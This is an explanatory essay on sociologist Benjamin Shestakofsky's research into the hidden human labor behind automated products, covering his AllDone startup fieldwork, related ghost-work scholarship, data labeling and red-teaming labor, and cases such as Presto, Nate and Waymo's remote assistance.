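# Benjamin Shestakofsky on the human labor behind automation and AI

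## Shestakofsky's argument and the research on hidden labor

Benjamin Shestakofsky is a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how digital technologies affect jobs, companies and the economy. Most of his published work on automation draws on a single fieldwork project. Between February 2012 and August 2013, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, he worked inside a San Francisco startup he calls by the pseudonym AllDone. The company ran a website where people looking for a plumber or a wedding photographer could collect quotes from local businesses. About 200 contractors in the Philippines did by hand much of the work that the site's software seemed to do, and ten more around Las Vegas talked to users on the phone.

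Shestakofsky argued from this that talk of full automation hides people like AllDone's contractors, and that companies use such workers partly because of technical limits and partly because of their own goals and investors. He has repeated the argument ever since, with changes of emphasis. It belongs to a wider body of research on hidden labor, meaning human work in digital products that is hidden from customers.

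### From a blog essay to a book

Shestakofsky first made this argument in a 2015 essay, revised in January 2016, for the blog of CASTAC, the American Anthropological Association's committee on the anthropology of science, technology and computing. He modeled it on the historian Raphael Samuel's 1977 account of how steam power multiplied manual jobs in Victorian Britain. Steam-driven fans and pumps let miners reach deeper coal, and the deeper mines needed more haulers, roof props and hand-bored holes. Shestakofsky wrote that AllDone's managers put people in and around their software for the same reasons Samuel's factory owners used manual workers: people were cheap and flexible.

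Shestakofsky's later journal article, *Working Algorithms* (2017), names two kinds of work. Computational labor is routine information processing that people do to support software or substitute for it. Emotional labor, an older sociological term for work on other people's feelings, here means calming, persuading and teaching the users of a software product. His dissertation, also titled *Working Algorithms* (2018), gives a fuller account and puts investors at the center. AllDone's executives kept changing their priorities as they pursued venture capital, which is money invested in a young company in return for part of its ownership. Each change left a new gap between what managers wanted and what the company could do, and people filled it. The research became a book in 2024, *Behind the Startup: How Venture Capital Shapes Work, Innovation, and Inequality*, whose title no longer mentions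 automation. The Princeton sociologist Janet Vertesi (2025) reviewed it together with a book on the surveillance of truckers and another on how algorithms control workers.

Two 2024 papers extend the argument toward AI. In *Cleaning up data work*, Shestakofsky returned to his notes on the Philippine team to examine how managers and contractors justified the arrangement to themselves. In *Relationships That Matter*, Narayan and Shestakofsky proposed studying AI at work through four relationships: between finance and technology, between monopoly and competition, between the makers and adopters of AI, and between high-status and low-status workers.

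Shestakofsky has also explained his views to Omnia, the magazine of Penn's School of Arts and Sciences, for two undated articles. The first probably dates from 2020 or 2021, since it mentions the pandemic and a "recent" paper of 2020. The second, *The Social Structures That Shape AI*, appeared between October 2024 and early April 2025 and presents his paper with Narayan. In it he applies his argument to chatbots, saying that funding sets the agenda for what companies build and that "AI development doesn't happen without these armies of low-status workers." He also mentions red teaming, in which workers try to provoke an AI system into harmful output so that its makers can fix the weakness, and warns that nobody yet understands how this affects the workers' health.

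These later statements extend the AllDone findings to a different kind of product. Shestakofsky's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists publications through September of that year, including a joint paper on red teaming, but none based on comparable fieldwork inside a company that builds AI models.

### Algorithms that people carry out

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that turns an input into an output, and it does not require a computer. A child doing long division follows one, and Shestakofsky told Omnia that people have carried out algorithms by hand for hundreds of years. So when a website promises that its algorithm will find the right plumber, a person at a laptop may be doing the search by following written rules, and the customer usually cannot tell.

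The people around a software product may be doing very different things. Some do training work, from which a model learns before release. Gray and Suri (2019), an anthropologist and a computer scientist whose book *Ghost Work* is the closest relative of Shestakofsky's research, describe a stay-at-home father named Justin who labeled pictures of "camelback couches" so that an image search could learn to recognize them. (Justin had to look up what a camelback couch was.)

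People do live work while the product is in use, either in place of the software or alongside it. Gray and Suri's example is an identity check that Uber introduced in 2016. A driver takes a selfie, and software compares it with the photo on file. If the driver has just shaved off a beard, the software may flag the account, and a worker in Hyderabad then has a limited time to compare the two photos while the passenger waits. Gray and Suri estimate that about one in a hundred American pickups involves such a check, or roughly 13,000 a day.

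User support is also live work, but it is directed at customers. AllDone's phone agents taught sellers how the site worked, soothed dissatisfied ones and talked some sellers into buying more expensive services.

Live work can become training work when a company saves the workers' answers and feeds them to a model. Still, the difference matters a great deal for any claim about automation. AI depends on human labor in both cases, but a model that has learned from labels can run without the people who made them, while a product that relies on live work stops or gets worse when the workers log off.

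AllDone's contractors mostly did live work and user support. According to Shestakofsky, they only occasionally helped teach software to replace them. Yet in *Cleaning up data work* he classes the same team's work as data work (the routine labeling, rating, cleaning and checking of information), which he defines as work that supports AI systems. The tasks do look similar to the workers, but evidence about people who kept a 2012 marketplace running does not automatically apply to people who label examples for a model.

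### Four claims that come apart

Shestakofsky's writings contain four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

The plainest claim is that systems companies present as automated often rely on people. In a short policy brief from April 2017, *How Software Automation Changes Work*, Shestakofsky pointed to the workers who rate Google's search results and those who label thousands of street images for self-driving cars. It is easy to show that such work exists, but fieldwork at one startup cannot establish how common it is or how much of it a given product needs.

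Shestakofsky also offers an explanation of which tasks companies give to people. For part of AllDone's work, he accepts the obvious explanation that companies use people for whatever software cannot yet do. But he also found what he calls reverse substitution, which means giving people a task that software could do, because writing the software would cost more. Whether the software seemed worth the cost depended on what else the engineers had to build, which depended heavily on what investors wanted to see next. This is the most original part of his argument, and it would have been hard to observe from outside the company.

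Other writing offers some looser support for the argument. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* recalls the startup X.ai, which advertised an automated assistant for scheduling meetings. Bloomberg reported in 2016 that human trainers were reviewing almost all of its incoming email, and noted that the prospect of venture capital may have encouraged startups to present ordinary work as advanced technology. This concerns how companies describe their workers rather than why they use them, but investors' expectations influence both.

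Shestakofsky's prediction that human work will remain relevant rests on a technical argument and an organizational one, and the technical one has held up less well. In the CASTAC essay he thought it likely that AI would fall short of human cognition "for the foreseeable future," and he named vetting content and gathering data from disparate sources as tasks that were expensive to program. Language models now do both routinely. The organizational argument is that companies keep changing their products, and every change creates work that no one has automated yet. This argument doesn't depend on a limit to what AI can do, but it does assume that people remain the quicker or cheaper way to do the new work. Reverse substitution in particular loses its purpose once software becomes cheap enough to write.

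Finally, Shestakofsky holds that these workers deserve more recognition and better conditions. The 2017 brief discusses a higher minimum wage, a larger tax credit for low earners and a guaranteed minimum income, although it presents them largely as other analysts' proposals. In the earlier of the two magazine pieces, he told Omnia that he saw hope in platforms that workers own and run. None of this depends on the forecast, because a job that will disappear in two years can still pay badly now.

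### Ghost work, humans-as-a-service, heteromation

Gray and Suri use the term "ghost work" for the human work behind apps and AI that customers do not see. Their evidence is much broader than Shestakofsky's. Over five years, their team conducted more than 200 interviews and collected tens of thousands of survey responses from workers in the United States and India. They compared four platforms: Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks; a similar system Microsoft built for its own use; the startup LeadGenius; and Amara, a nonprofit site for captions and translation. One worker they describe, Joan in Houston, made about $40 in a ten-hour day on Mechanical Turk, some of it by judging pictures that social media users had flagged as offensive.

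Gray and Suri's main theoretical idea is the "paradox of automation's last mile." The last mile is whatever people can still do and computers cannot. Engineers use human workers to close that gap for one task, and the workers lose the task when the software learns it. By then, people want something new that the software can't do, which creates more temporary tasks. This kind of work therefore continues even as particular jobs disappear. Gray and Suri write that nobody can be sure whether the last mile will ever be completed.

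Reverse substitution falls outside that gap because it concerns tasks a computer could already do. Gray and Suri do describe companies using on-demand workers to test speculative projects and to avoid the obligations that come with full-time employees, but these motives mainly explain why the jobs are insecure. Shestakofsky adds to their account by asking why the human job existed at all when an engineer could have written a program.

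Shestakofsky reviewed *Ghost Work* for the *Industrial and Labor Relations Review* in 2019. A year earlier, in his dissertation, he had expressed a reservation about previous papers by Gray, Suri and their colleagues, and about other studies of online task work. He wrote that these studies revealed new roles for workers but lacked sustained observation of how organizations design and adopt the technology. The disagreement is about method and seems friendly. The dissertation thanks Gray for comments, and Shestakofsky lists a 2023 talk called "Can Ghost Work Become Good Work?" and the red-teaming paper, which Gray co-wrote.

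Lilly Irani, another scholar of this labor, supplies the phrase "humans-as-a-service." It echoes software-as-a-service, in which programmers plug another company's finished program into their own. Programmers can similarly call on a pool of people when they need them and drop them when they don't. Mechanical Turk let developers do this in code, by writing programs that assigned tasks to people and paid them automatically. As Shestakofsky reports it, Irani also argues that handing tedious tasks to other people lets engineers innovate faster and makes their own work look, and perhaps be, more creative.

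Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi use the word heteromation for systems that leave necessary tasks to people. Nardi applied it to AllDone in a comment on the CASTAC essay. She praised the fieldwork but was uneasy about what she called "the easy acceptance of low paid jobs." She wrote that without a guaranteed basic income, digital piecework is good only for capitalism. Shestakofsky replied that he shared the concern and had cut a section on policy for lack of space. Nardi treats the concept itself as a criticism of who profits, while Shestakofsky gives a lot of weight to contractors who told him they preferred AllDone to a night shift in a call center. It is fair to report that preference, but being better than such a shift is a low bar.

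Antonio Casilli, a professor at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, defines this labor most broadly. In an interview with Martijn Arets in *The myth of automation*, he counts ordinary smartphone users as digital workers because they train AI systems without pay whenever they pick out traffic lights to prove they are human. He roughly estimates that there are 150 million data workers worldwide and says that monthly pay in Kenya is around $400. He proposes regulation, worker-owned platforms, and a tax on large technology companies to fund a basic income for data workers. He also makes the firmest prediction of the group, that data work will remain necessary for as long as companies develop AI. The current number of data workers cannot establish this without evidence that AI systems will keep needing human labels and checks as they improve. Shestakofsky's more conditional claim, that the need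 depends on the company and its circumstances, is easier to defend.

### Anonymous crowds and a lasting team

Much of this research deals with task platforms, where workers complete jobs, some paying as little as one cent, for clients they never meet. The clients know nothing about the workers either. When Gray asked people who hired through such platforms about their workers, one answered, "Why would I want to know that!?"

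AllDone also found its Philippine contractors through a freelancing platform, but it kept them on in open-ended positions, with managers, training on the company's own systems, and the chance of a raise or promotion. Shestakofsky reports that only a handful of the 200 left in a typical month. The workers were still independent contractors, without health coverage or social security contributions from the company. According to *Cleaning up data work*, companies increasingly bring data work inside organizations in this way because they want more consistent and accurate results.

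Shestakofsky's study was limited to one team at one company, but it let him see both the engineers' side of the work and the contractors'. A researcher who interviews workers on Mechanical Turk learns what a task pays and how it feels to do, but rarely why an engineer decided to send it there. Shestakofsky sat in the San Francisco office, heard the engineers weigh a week of programming against hiring a few more contractors, and wrote many of the contractors' instructions himself.

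The setting also changes the moral question. The usual complaint about anonymous platforms is that nobody on the other side knows or cares who does the work. At AllDone, managers knew the contractors and tried to build fun, friendly relationships with them. The contractors in turn treated the Americans as benevolent patrons, partly to keep them feeling responsible. Shestakofsky found that this warmth helped produce reliable data and also helped keep a vast inequality in place.

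## How workers stood in for software at the startup AllDone

### Nineteen months as an employee

Shestakofsky wanted to know what kept young technology workers in San Francisco committed to their companies; he did not set out to study automation. A friend introduced him to one of AllDone's founders, and according to Omnia, he took a job there in exchange for research access. He started as an unpaid intern one day a week and had paid part-time work within a month. One of his early assignments involved the team in the Philippines. A few months later he became a full-time manager in charge of the phone agents around Las Vegas and the people in the Philippines who answered customers' emails. He visited the Philippines three times and Las Vegas nine times.

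For most of this period about 20 people worked in the San Francisco office. The site had opened nationwide in early 2010 and covered more than 600 kinds of service. By June 2013 more than 250,000 sellers had signed up, and AllDone was sending them over 100,000 customer requests a month.

Shestakofsky's job let him observe managers' decisions closely, but he learned much less about what the contractors said among themselves. He did not understand Tagalog, he supervised many of the people he studied, and by his own account he mostly saw how they behaved in front of managers. He also held a small stock option grant. He acknowledges that he may have influenced what he observed. To limit this, he stuck closely to his superiors' plans and asked subordinates for their opinions before giving his own. He does not claim that AllDone was typical of startups.

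### One request, from form to quote

In 2012, a customer who wanted lawn care typed the service into a box on AllDone's website, ticked the jobs she needed, such as mowing and leaf raking, and entered the size of her lawn and when and how often she wanted the work done. She could add details in her own words. After she clicked "Submit," she saw a message that quotes would arrive by email within 24 hours.

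A contractor in the Philippines then opened her request on a web page built for the purpose. The contractor deleted any request that looked fraudulent. In his CASTAC essay, Shestakofsky gives the example of "Mickey Mouse of Orlando, FL," who wanted a dog trainer for Pluto. If the request seemed genuine, the contractor looked through a list of local sellers in related trades and selected all the suitable ones. Software then notified those sellers by email or text message. Any seller who wanted the job paid AllDone a fee to send the customer a quote. If no seller sent a quote, a contractor sent her an apology.

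The customer saw only a form and then some quotes, as if a program had done everything. Contractors had also worked on the seller profiles she compared, correcting the spelling, checking professional licenses against state databases and looking for the sellers' names in the national sex offender registry.

Still, software did much of the work. It collected the request, drew up the list of possible sellers and sent the notices. Between those steps, people judged whether the request was real and which sellers could do the job.

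Requests to AllDone rose almost 50 percent in the first quarter of 2012 and another 75 percent in the second. The company kept up by expanding its matching team from 30 people to 68 in those six months, and it eventually trained nearly 100 people to do the job around the clock.

Managers in San Francisco wrote out the steps in plain English, sometimes with decision trees, so that everyone would produce the same result. Team leaders in the Philippines checked the instructions for ambiguities before anyone started work. Executives called the team their "human machine." Its members worked an average of 31 hours a week. Pay averaged about $2 an hour for ordinary team members, and $2.50 with managers included.

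### Three reasons to use people

Shestakofsky divides computational labor into three kinds, according to why AllDone gave the work to people.

Nonroutine tasks were hard to reduce to rules that a program could follow. In early 2012 AllDone surveyed its sellers about local business conditions and published the results, hoping that other websites would link to them and raise AllDone's search ranking. Two managers had a team of about two dozen contractors look for everyone in the United States who might write about the survey. The contractors searched the web for names, email addresses, Twitter handles and employers, and compiled a list of 50,000 contacts, including journalists, bloggers, politicians and think tanks. An automated system sent out "personalized" emails, and the contractors recorded the replies and followed up with people who hadn't answered. They worked more than 11,000 hours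 over three and a half months. The project brought in hundreds of links and 50 times as many stories as a public relations firm AllDone had hired for the same purpose. Managers then dissolved the team, dismissing some members and moving others to new tasks.

The case explains AllDone's choice well, but language models can now do this kind of gathering, so it is a poor guide to what a company would do today.

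In reverse substitution, by contrast, workers did a task that software could have done. An engineer called Bill (all the names are pseudonyms) wanted to know whether customers would contact a seller more often if they could see information from the seller's page on Yelp, a review site. Yelp offered programmers tools for adding this automatically, but Bill didn't want to spend time learning them for a feature that might fail, so he had contractors look up 9,000 sellers by hand. The information made no statistically significant difference, and he dropped the idea without having to write the software.

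Shestakofsky also counts the matching of customers with sellers as reverse substitution, but this case is less clear. AllDone's engineers believed that good matching software would take too much of their time, and he describes no attempt to test that estimate. Simpler software might well have been possible in 2012. But when the engineers later automated matching, they trained a program on the contractors' past choices, so that earlier work became training data. The program needed a large record of human decisions, which the contractors had to create first.

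Workarounds, the last kind, existed because other companies were trying to detect automation. Search engines favored pages containing phrases that people often searched for, such as "best locksmith." AllDone could have used a program to produce such text, but search engines penalized websites when they detected automated writing. Contractors therefore wrote about 50,000 descriptions of sellers' services a month. In the second quarter of 2012, the writing team grew from 37 people to 53, and managers switched from hourly pay to payment per piece to speed up the work. These jobs could end if the search engines' rules changed or if AllDone's ability to get around them did.

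### Calming the sellers

The ten agents around Las Vegas spent their days talking to people. Almost all were women, most were middle-aged, and few had a college degree. They worked from home as contractors, typically for $10 an hour.

Many sellers had signed up without understanding the site. Shestakofsky sat with the team's leader, Carol, during a 15-minute call with Ted, a furniture refinisher who hardly seemed to know what AllDone was. Carol found his account, explained that a customer had sent a request, and told him how the site worked and what a reply would cost. Other callers thought AllDone had cheated them, because they had paid to send quotes and heard nothing back. The agents gave some of them refunds and taught others to write better messages. They could also be blunt. An agent named Nancy asked one disappointed seller whether he won every job he went after outside AllDone. (He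 didn't.)

This emotional labor mattered most when AllDone changed its prices. Many sellers had been paying a flat monthly fee for unlimited quotes. Executives wanted to charge for each quote instead, using an internal currency called coins, which meant that some of the most active sellers would pay up to ten times as much. After a test announcement by automated email went badly, Carol and Nancy phoned nearly 100 sellers. Most were furious but agreed to try the new system. After months of further tests, the team called nearly 5,000 of AllDone's most valuable subscribers over five weeks. The agents listened to insults for eight hours a day, and Shestakofsky writes that all of them ended up in tears.

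Revenue rose afterwards, and AllDone's president, Carter, later wrote that the company could not have made the change without the Las Vegas team. The evidence for this is thin, though he may have been right. The head of engineering based his comparison on a test of eleven emails that drew five negative replies. Shestakofsky reports no controlled experiment, although AllDone routinely ran them on details as small as an email's subject line. Half of the sellers who had been sending five or more quotes a month sent none after the change.

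There is better evidence that the calls helped AllDone improve its offer. The agents passed on sellers' objections, and during the tests the company lowered the price of a coin, changed its refund policy and cut the number of sellers who could compete for each request from ten to five.

### What investors wanted next

Venture capitalists make money by selling their shares at a higher price than they paid. A startup therefore raises money in rounds, and before each one it has to convince investors that it has become more valuable. In *Behind the Startup*, Shestakofsky attributes the gaps that people filled at AllDone to this pressure to grow. His dissertation calls these gaps "lags" and follows them through three phases of about six months each.

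In the first phase, from February to July 2012, AllDone had just raised its first large round of funding and wanted more users quickly. Its four engineers were spending at least half their time recruiting others, so the software could not yet do everything managers planned. Shestakofsky calls this gap machine lag. Contractors in the Philippines did the work the software could not.

From August 2012 to February 2013, AllDone's priority was revenue. The company was spending more than it earned, and its chief executive, Peter, warned the staff that investors in a second round would want numbers as proof. He set a target of more than doubling monthly revenue within six months. AllDone introduced new prices to meet this target, which made human lag worse. Sellers who already found the site confusing now had to accept higher charges too, and the Las Vegas agents had to win them over.

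In the third phase, which began in March 2013, AllDone raised $12.5 million in its second funding round. Its new investors expected specialist managers and more formal procedures, and Shestakofsky uses the term "organizational lag" for the gap between these expectations and the existing company. The money also paid for many more engineers, but this did not end machine lag, because new features created new work for people.

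With the coins, sellers now had to pay before they could ask a customer for more details, and they complained. AllDone let some of them ask questions for free, and a number used the questions to pass on their phone numbers and avoid the fee. Engineers wrote a filter to remove phone numbers, but sellers got past it by spelling out the digits. Finally, AllDone had contractors in the Philippines read every question and answer, day and night, before passing it on.

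Engineers were automating the fraud checks and the matching, work that occupied nearly half of the 200 contractors. Managers prepared for layoffs, but none happened. Over the next two years, the number of engineers rose from eight to 50 and the Philippine team grew to about 800. A year later, the Philippine team had shrunk to about 450. Shestakofsky takes this as evidence that automation and human work can grow together.

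The figures give weaker support than they first appear to. At the peak, 600 of the 800 contractors were writing text for search engines, and AllDone later halved that group because the text seemed to be losing its effect. All the other jobs together employed about 200 people at the peak and about 150 after the cut. In mid-2012 they employed roughly 150, after subtracting the writers from a total of 200. These numbers are rounded and come from slightly different dates, so they allow only a rough comparison. But they suggest that most of the growth came from one workaround, the search-engine text, and that the rest of the team stayed about the same size while AllDone's business expanded enormously. New tasks did replace automated ones, but they did not need many more people.

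The growth in telephone work was clearer, but the original agents did not benefit from it. They expected a raise after AllDone received the $12.5 million investment. A former colleague had already complained to the tax authorities that AllDone wrongly classed its agents as independent contractors, and the company's lawyer agreed with her. AllDone moved the agents onto the payroll of an outside firm, so it did not have to offer them the same health benefits as its San Francisco staff. Carter resisted a raise for weeks. San Francisco employees had just celebrated the investment with a trip to wine country and $500 each in cash. Carol eventually got her team $12 an hour.

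In August 2014 AllDone closed the Las Vegas team. The company had come to value the team's work highly, but it preferred to give that work to other people. An office near Salt Lake City took it over, with better pay and benefits. The office soon had more than 100 agents, and by 2017 it had around 250.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to venture capital. Executives said openly that they were choosing goals with the next investors in mind, and the work changed soon afterwards, which fits Shestakofsky's account well. But a company without outside investors can also run short of programmers, face competitors and find cheap labor attractive. Separating these causes would require comparing AllDone with such a company. Shestakofsky expected larger firms in stable markets to reorganize more slowly and perhaps to automate more.

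### A team in one office, a family in the other

New employees in San Francisco received an email in which the founders described AllDone as "a professional sports team, not a family." The website for recruits in the Philippines described the company as "a community and a family."

In *Cleaning up data work*, Shestakofsky argues that friendly relations between managers and contractors made unequal terms feel acceptable to both sides. His dissertation describes how managers flew to the Philippines to hold parties for the contractors. They asked about people's families and hobbies, avoided talking about work, and told everyone they loved them. Contractors welcomed them at airports with banners showing the managers' faces and made them scrapbooks full of affectionate messages. One contractor thanked the bosses on behalf of "lowly people like me."

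Carter was plainly uneasy about some of this. He wrote to the San Francisco office that people had spent several days' earnings on bus tickets to come and thank him for jobs that paid $2.50 an hour. But he concluded that nothing would satisfy him more than creating thousands more such jobs. Another manager argued that even with twice the pay, the contractors would be less happy if the company didn't treat them well, but nobody seems to have suggested both raising their pay and treating them well.

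Because managers felt an obligation to the workers, Carter and Peter spent months looking for another company to take on the matching team when automation threatened it. In the end, they found other jobs at AllDone for most of the team.

The contractors had good reasons to want to keep these jobs. Call center workers in the Philippines usually worked from 11 at night until 7 in the morning, commuted up to two hours each way, and dealt with angry callers while managers listened in. AllDone's contractors worked at home, and few of them dealt with customers. Malinda, a trained nurse who could not find a nursing job, had spent three years in a call center. At AllDone she still started at three in the morning, but she could stop to make her children's breakfast. John, who had worked in the Middle East for ten years and illegally as a janitor in London, called the job a blessing because he could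 live at home.

In an anonymous company survey, the contractors gave AllDone an average of 9.5 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend working there to a friend. Even though their employer ran the survey, the score is strong evidence that they valued the job, but it doesn't show whether they thought the terms were fair.

AllDone's workers in the Philippines also had complaints. The company was not legally established there, so it could not give them the proof of employment they needed to get credit. Some found the work boring or lonely. Others lost income when managers assigned them fewer hours than they expected, and some struggled with power cuts and crowded homes. Several wanted higher wages or a share in the company.

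These demands became harder to deflect as AllDone grew richer. New managers introduced performance targets and spent less time on friendship, and one longtime contractor told Shestakofsky that the company had become like the rest of the outsourcing industry. At a dinner in Manila after a third round of investment, team members said they wanted employee status with benefits, and an office to use when storms cut off their power and internet. Veronica, who had led the Philippine team from the start, told Shestakofsky that AllDone could easily register as a company there. Registering would require it to pay local taxes and provide those benefits.

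## Human work in present AI products and how companies describe it

AllDone's contractors worked while customers waited for quotes, but people do much of the work on current AI products before the first customer uses them. The amount of work they do afterward varies greatly between products and is often hard to judge from companies' public statements.

### Preparing a model

The simplest training work is still labeling, such as drawing a box around every cyclist in a street photograph. To train chatbots, workers write sample answers or choose the better of two answers to the same question. Developers can then train a second model to predict those choices and use its scores to adjust the chatbot.

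As models have improved, developers have turned to professionals for harder problems. A lawyer might write up a tricky case with a sample solution and a grading guide that lists what a good answer must contain. An automated grader can then apply that guide to thousands of attempts. Mercor, which recruits people for such work, says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Having an account does not guarantee work. When the Discord server of Mindrift, another platform, reached 10,000 members, a worker named Tasneem told the Pulitzer Center that there was "definitely not enough work for 10,000 people." A Mindrift spokesperson said that the supply of tasks fluctuates. The platform's recruiting is enough to explain this shortage, without assuming that AI is replacing its own trainers.

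Data labelers' pay depends heavily on where they live. Kenyan labelers often earn just a few dollars a day, according to 404 Media, and their association is campaigning for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. AFP reports that pay is much higher in the United States and Europe, where the industry is expanding, but that most labelers live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education. The American workers include some of the thousands who rate answers from Google's AI. Varsha Bansal's Guardian investigation of these raters begins with a technical writer in Texas whom a recruiter approached on LinkedIn about a vaguely titled job. Casilli (2025) republished the investigation with approval in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

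In Omnia's *‘Never Again’* (2024), Shestakofsky said of this American workforce that traditional outsourcing companies increasingly organize data work, which creates "more deeply embedded employment relationships." This arrangement sounds much like AllDone's lasting team in the Philippines, and it may not make workers more secure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes accusations of underpayment and wage theft against outsourcing companies. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a former worker for a large annotation company recalls that it treated its freelancers much like employees without giving them the same protections. AllDone's phone agents in Las Vegas made the same complaint.

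### Testing for harm and moderating content

Red teamers also work on the model before release. Some look for security holes. Others try to make the model write something racist or sexist, and then have to read the output. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), including Shestakofsky and Gray, note in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that repeated exposure to such material has harmed content moderators and crowd workers. They ask whether it also harms red teamers but don't answer, because the paper is a workshop proposal. They knew of hardly any research on red teamers, and non-disclosure agreements hide much of the work. Red teamers can be employees, contracted experts, volunteers or crowd workers, so their risks and pay probably differ a great deal.

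Published testing seems to be moving toward specialists. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists nine works that used subject experts, all from 2025 or 2026, and only two that used crowd workers, from 2022 and 2024. Such a list would not include companies' confidential internal testing.

Content moderators do live work on social platforms, where software sorts the posts and people make the hardest decisions. *Don't Be Fooled* (Vertesi 2024) reports that Sarah Roberts of UCLA, a co-author of the red-teaming paper, has found that this work harms the mental health of Meta's moderators. Better software can leave fewer posts for people to judge, but new posts keep arriving.

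Some people have stood in for chatbots. Asia, the secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told 404 Media that he had worked as the person behind AI sex bots and that the work left him unable to be intimate with his wife.

### Just Walk Out and "pre-automation"

Amazon's Just Walk Out technology let shoppers take goods off the shelf and leave, and it billed them automatically. In 2023 the technology site The Information reported that more than 1,000 workers in India had trained the system and checked some of its sales by hand. An anonymous source who had worked on it said that every 1,000 sales required as many as 700 of these checks. Amazon disputed this account and told Scientific American that "far fewer" workers annotated shopping data than the reports suggested, but would not give a number. In April 2024 the Amazon executive Dilip Kumar wrote that human reviewers are common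 in any AI system where accuracy is highly valued.

Kumar is right that such review is common, but a company could say so whether it checked five sales in 1,000 or 700. A check is training work if it is done afterwards to improve the model and doesn't hold up the shopper's bill, and live work if the bill has to wait for it. Amazon has given no figure, and the competing account rests on one anonymous source, so nobody outside the company can say how much of each kind of work there was.

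Vertesi was more critical, writing that Amazon had "merely relied on Indian workers" to go through camera footage, although even by the highest reported figure, workers reviewed at most 700 of every 1,000 sales. She treats the case as an example of "pre-automation," a term she and colleagues at Princeton use for companies that employ people to do the tasks an automated system was supposed to do.

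The word "pre-automation" suggests a waiting period in which people do the job until the software is ready. Irina Raicu, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some companies seem to regard these workers as "an interim step." Vertesi's definition emphasizes that the company meanwhile attracts investors' money, benefits from unpaid labor, and weakens the rules of an industry it hopes to monopolize. On this definition, pre-automation can benefit a company even if the software never works.

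Vertesi, also citing Shestakofsky's book, writes that AllDone's American engineers were so busy interviewing recruits and growing the company to please investors that the startup offshored its "entire 'AI' product" to the Philippines. She is right about the engineers, but "entire" goes too far, since AllDone's software handled several steps. Her term fits AllDone's matching team well, since the engineers later trained a program on the team's choices, but it is a poor fit for the writing team, which AllDone used to get around search engines that penalized automated text.

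### Presto and Nate

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described how it worked in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Speech recognition turned the customer's words into text. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software read a confirmation back to the customer. In the first version of Presto's own technology, which reached restaurants in September 2022, a person entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a person about 70 percent of the time for the rest of that year.

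Presto meanwhile told investors that its product eliminated human order taking, and it reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent. An order counted toward these rates if the restaurant's staff did not have to touch it, even when someone abroad had typed it in. Some executives saw the problem, and one warned in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work." The SEC also found that Presto had described another company's technology as its own.

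In August 2023, Presto was still claiming that its system took over 95 percent of orders without human intervention, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*. Presto explained the role of its workers in filings that autumn, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, reported that the settlement involved no money and that Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. A week before the SEC's order, Presto (2025) announced the sale of its assets to a group of investors who took the business private. Presto has since introduced a version called Pure AI, which passes the orders it can't handle to restaurant staff instead of workers outside the restaurant.

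The shopping app Nate promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, an April 2025 press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI handled everything except a few "edge cases." Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand. Morris (2025) reported in Fortune that workers in Romania handled orders too. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the automation rate secret and raised more than $40 million.

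Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil suit. These remain allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent. News outlets do not appear to have reported an outcome by early December 2026.

The Presto and Nate cases are about misleading investors, and neither settles what a company owes drive-through customers or the workers who type in their orders. The cases fit Shestakofsky's emphasis on venture capital, since both companies were raising money on the strength of their automation, but this is an inference, not a connection he has made himself.

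### Seventy people and 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxis are harder to judge, because the software does nearly all the driving and people help only occasionally. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles about their remote staff, and his office published the replies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo wrote that a car in an ambiguous situation sends a request to a pool of agents. An agent may answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car stays in control and can reject the advice. According to Waymo, the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers.

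Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, and roughly half of all its agents are in the Philippines. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. That is less than 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests, so they could not be secretly driving the fleet.

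Even a few seconds of remote advice can affect safety. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report that Markey's office wrote from the replies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The engineer Philip Koopman, a critic of the industry, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the real question is whether the car and its remote helper are acceptably safe together.

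Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, while Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Motional told Markey that it can turn its remote staff's solutions into training data, so that its cars need less help later. AllDone made similar use of its staff's live work when it automated its matching.

All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued, reasonably, that the raw number of requests is uninformative because most of them resolve themselves. But it also withheld how often a person's input changed the car's driving plan, which Markey had asked about too. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) covers Markey's response to the companies' answers.

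### Labor that grows with use

An invented example shows why the difference between live work and training work matters so much. Suppose an app sends 50 of every 1,000 uses to a person, who spends two minutes on each:

50 reviews × 2 minutes = 100 minutes of labor per 1,000 uses

A million uses a month would take about 1,670 hours of work, or roughly ten full-time workers. Ten million would take about a hundred workers, unless the software improved.

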